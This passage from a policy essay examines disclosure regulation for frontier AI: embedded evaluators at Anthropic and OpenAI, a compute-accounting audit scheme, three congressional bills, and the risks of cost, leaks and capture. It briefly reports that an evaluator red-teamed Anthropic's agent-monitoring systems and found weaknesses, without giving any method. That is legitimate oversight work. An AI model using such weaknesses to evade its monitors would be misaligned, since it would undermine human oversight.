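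The state could use revenue or spending to decide which companies have to file, and compute or capability to decide which have to test. Otherwise it will need people inside the companies who can see the records.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

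An evaluator with inside access can find things that no filing would contain. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such an evaluator could also see whether a developer dropped a test after a worrying trial run.

The redaction terms limit what everyone else learns, as they did with METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR, which is better than trusting Anthropic. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter more, because a critical report is much less useful after the model's release. A fixed limit on delays, such as 30 days, would reduce that risk. Evaluators could also be required to state whether a redaction would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

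Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, whether or not it acts on that reason.

The arrangement may soon become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

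### Accounting for every hour of computing

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to audit how AI companies use their chips. They designed it to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, but it could also show whether a model had crossed a regulatory compute threshold.

A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, the log would also link to the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle, with the rest going to safeguards, other research and customer use that feeds back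 into training. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If it had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. At 2%, a single sample would include one about 45% of the time, but at least one of 13 independent samples over six months almost certainly would. This works only if readers can recognize a mislabelled project from a description that the company itself wrote.

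Dean and Larsen say that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. Their biggest worries include computing done outside the company's own systems and capability research labeled as something else. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that accuracy carried over to a single model, an auditor could be fairly sure that a reported 0.9 × 10^26 operations was below California's line, but not a reported 0.95 × 10^26. The European guidelines allow an error of 30%.

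They also want the company to publish these figures where false statements carry penalties. A company could start by including them in its safety framework under California's law, and later put them in its financial reports. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives check the figures more carefully, since the executives would be liable for mistakes. The logs would still be most useful if companies began keeping them before any dispute, because a year of computing is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

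### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The last row of the table is a judgement about how each proposal's most distinctive feature would affect disclosure.

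| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when models harm outsiders unintentionally |
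| Cause of silence it would do most about | Depends on what the regulator asks for | Skipped tests | Unreported internal models and incidents |

The MONITOR Act would change the consequences of not testing a model. At present, a developer can release an untested model and leave readers unsure what it can do. If the developer needed approval, it would have to persuade the regulator first, so it couldn't release a model without testing it. It would still prefer an easy test, and the regulator would have to know enough to refuse one. Requiring approval before release also does little about models that a company never plans to release.

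VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he calls "a secret regulatory regime". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. That would improve disclosure even if the decisions stayed the same, because developers and the public would know what evidence the government required.

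Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would answer to the government, so a developer couldn't end their access after a critical report. They would also see internal models. The liability rule would give developers a stronger reason to monitor models during testing, but it might make employees more careful about what they write down. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in January 2027, it would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

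The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers, which may make it easier to pass. But Congress hasn't moved quickly on any AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote.

However Congress defines an advanced model, some developers' models will fall just short of the definition. Requiring a short filing from all large developers would be a small addition to any of the three bills.

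### Cost, leaks, capture and the case for a narrow law

If every AI developer had to run the full set of tests, small developers would pay a much larger share of their revenue than big ones, as small companies did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duties that increase in steps would avoid most of this, since a small developer would file one page. For the largest developers, cost is a weak objection to mandatory disclosure, because even $10 million of testing a year is minor compared with what they spend on computing. Their scarcest resource is probably the time of the few employees who understand both the model and its risks, and long reports could take those people away from safety work.

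A regulator that holds every developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work on encryption. Regulators can reduce the danger by collecting less. For example, they can collect a compute total, which doesn't let anyone rebuild the model. Officials or evaluators can read more sensitive material, such as the details of weapons tests, at the company without taking copies. Some risk remains because people take what they have learned to their next job.

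People move between these institutions. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a field with few experts and don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they make rules about waiting periods and conflicts of interest worth having.

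Large developers could also shape the rules in their favour by supporting heavy duties that small competitors can't afford, or light ones that head off something stricter. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Steps protect small companies from heavy duties but don't stop large developers from lobbying for light ones. To counter that lobbying, lawmakers mainly need advice from people who don't work for the developers.

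Reason Foundation makes the best argument for keeping the law narrow. It praises California for requiring developers to disclose information without telling them how to build models, since there is no agreed way yet to measure dangerous behaviour. It worries that companies will file quarterly reports as a formality, even when nothing has changed, and that officials will miss the important facts among the routine ones. It also wants states to use the same definitions so that developers don't face a dozen different laws.

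The concern about routine filings is sound, because regulators have few staff, and a filing that nobody reads can mislead the public into thinking somebody has checked it. A developer could also bury a bad result in a long report. Officials should therefore ask for fewer facts, in a standard format, and let a company with nothing new to report say so in one signed sentence.

But a law can be narrow in how much it requires or in how many companies it covers, and covering few companies lets developers below the line withhold information. Reason Foundation itself expects a fixed compute line to become a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. The narrow law would then miss the models it was written for, and their developers wouldn't have to disclose what those models can do. Requiring one page from many developers and much more from a few would keep most of the advantages of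 a narrow law while still covering models below the line.
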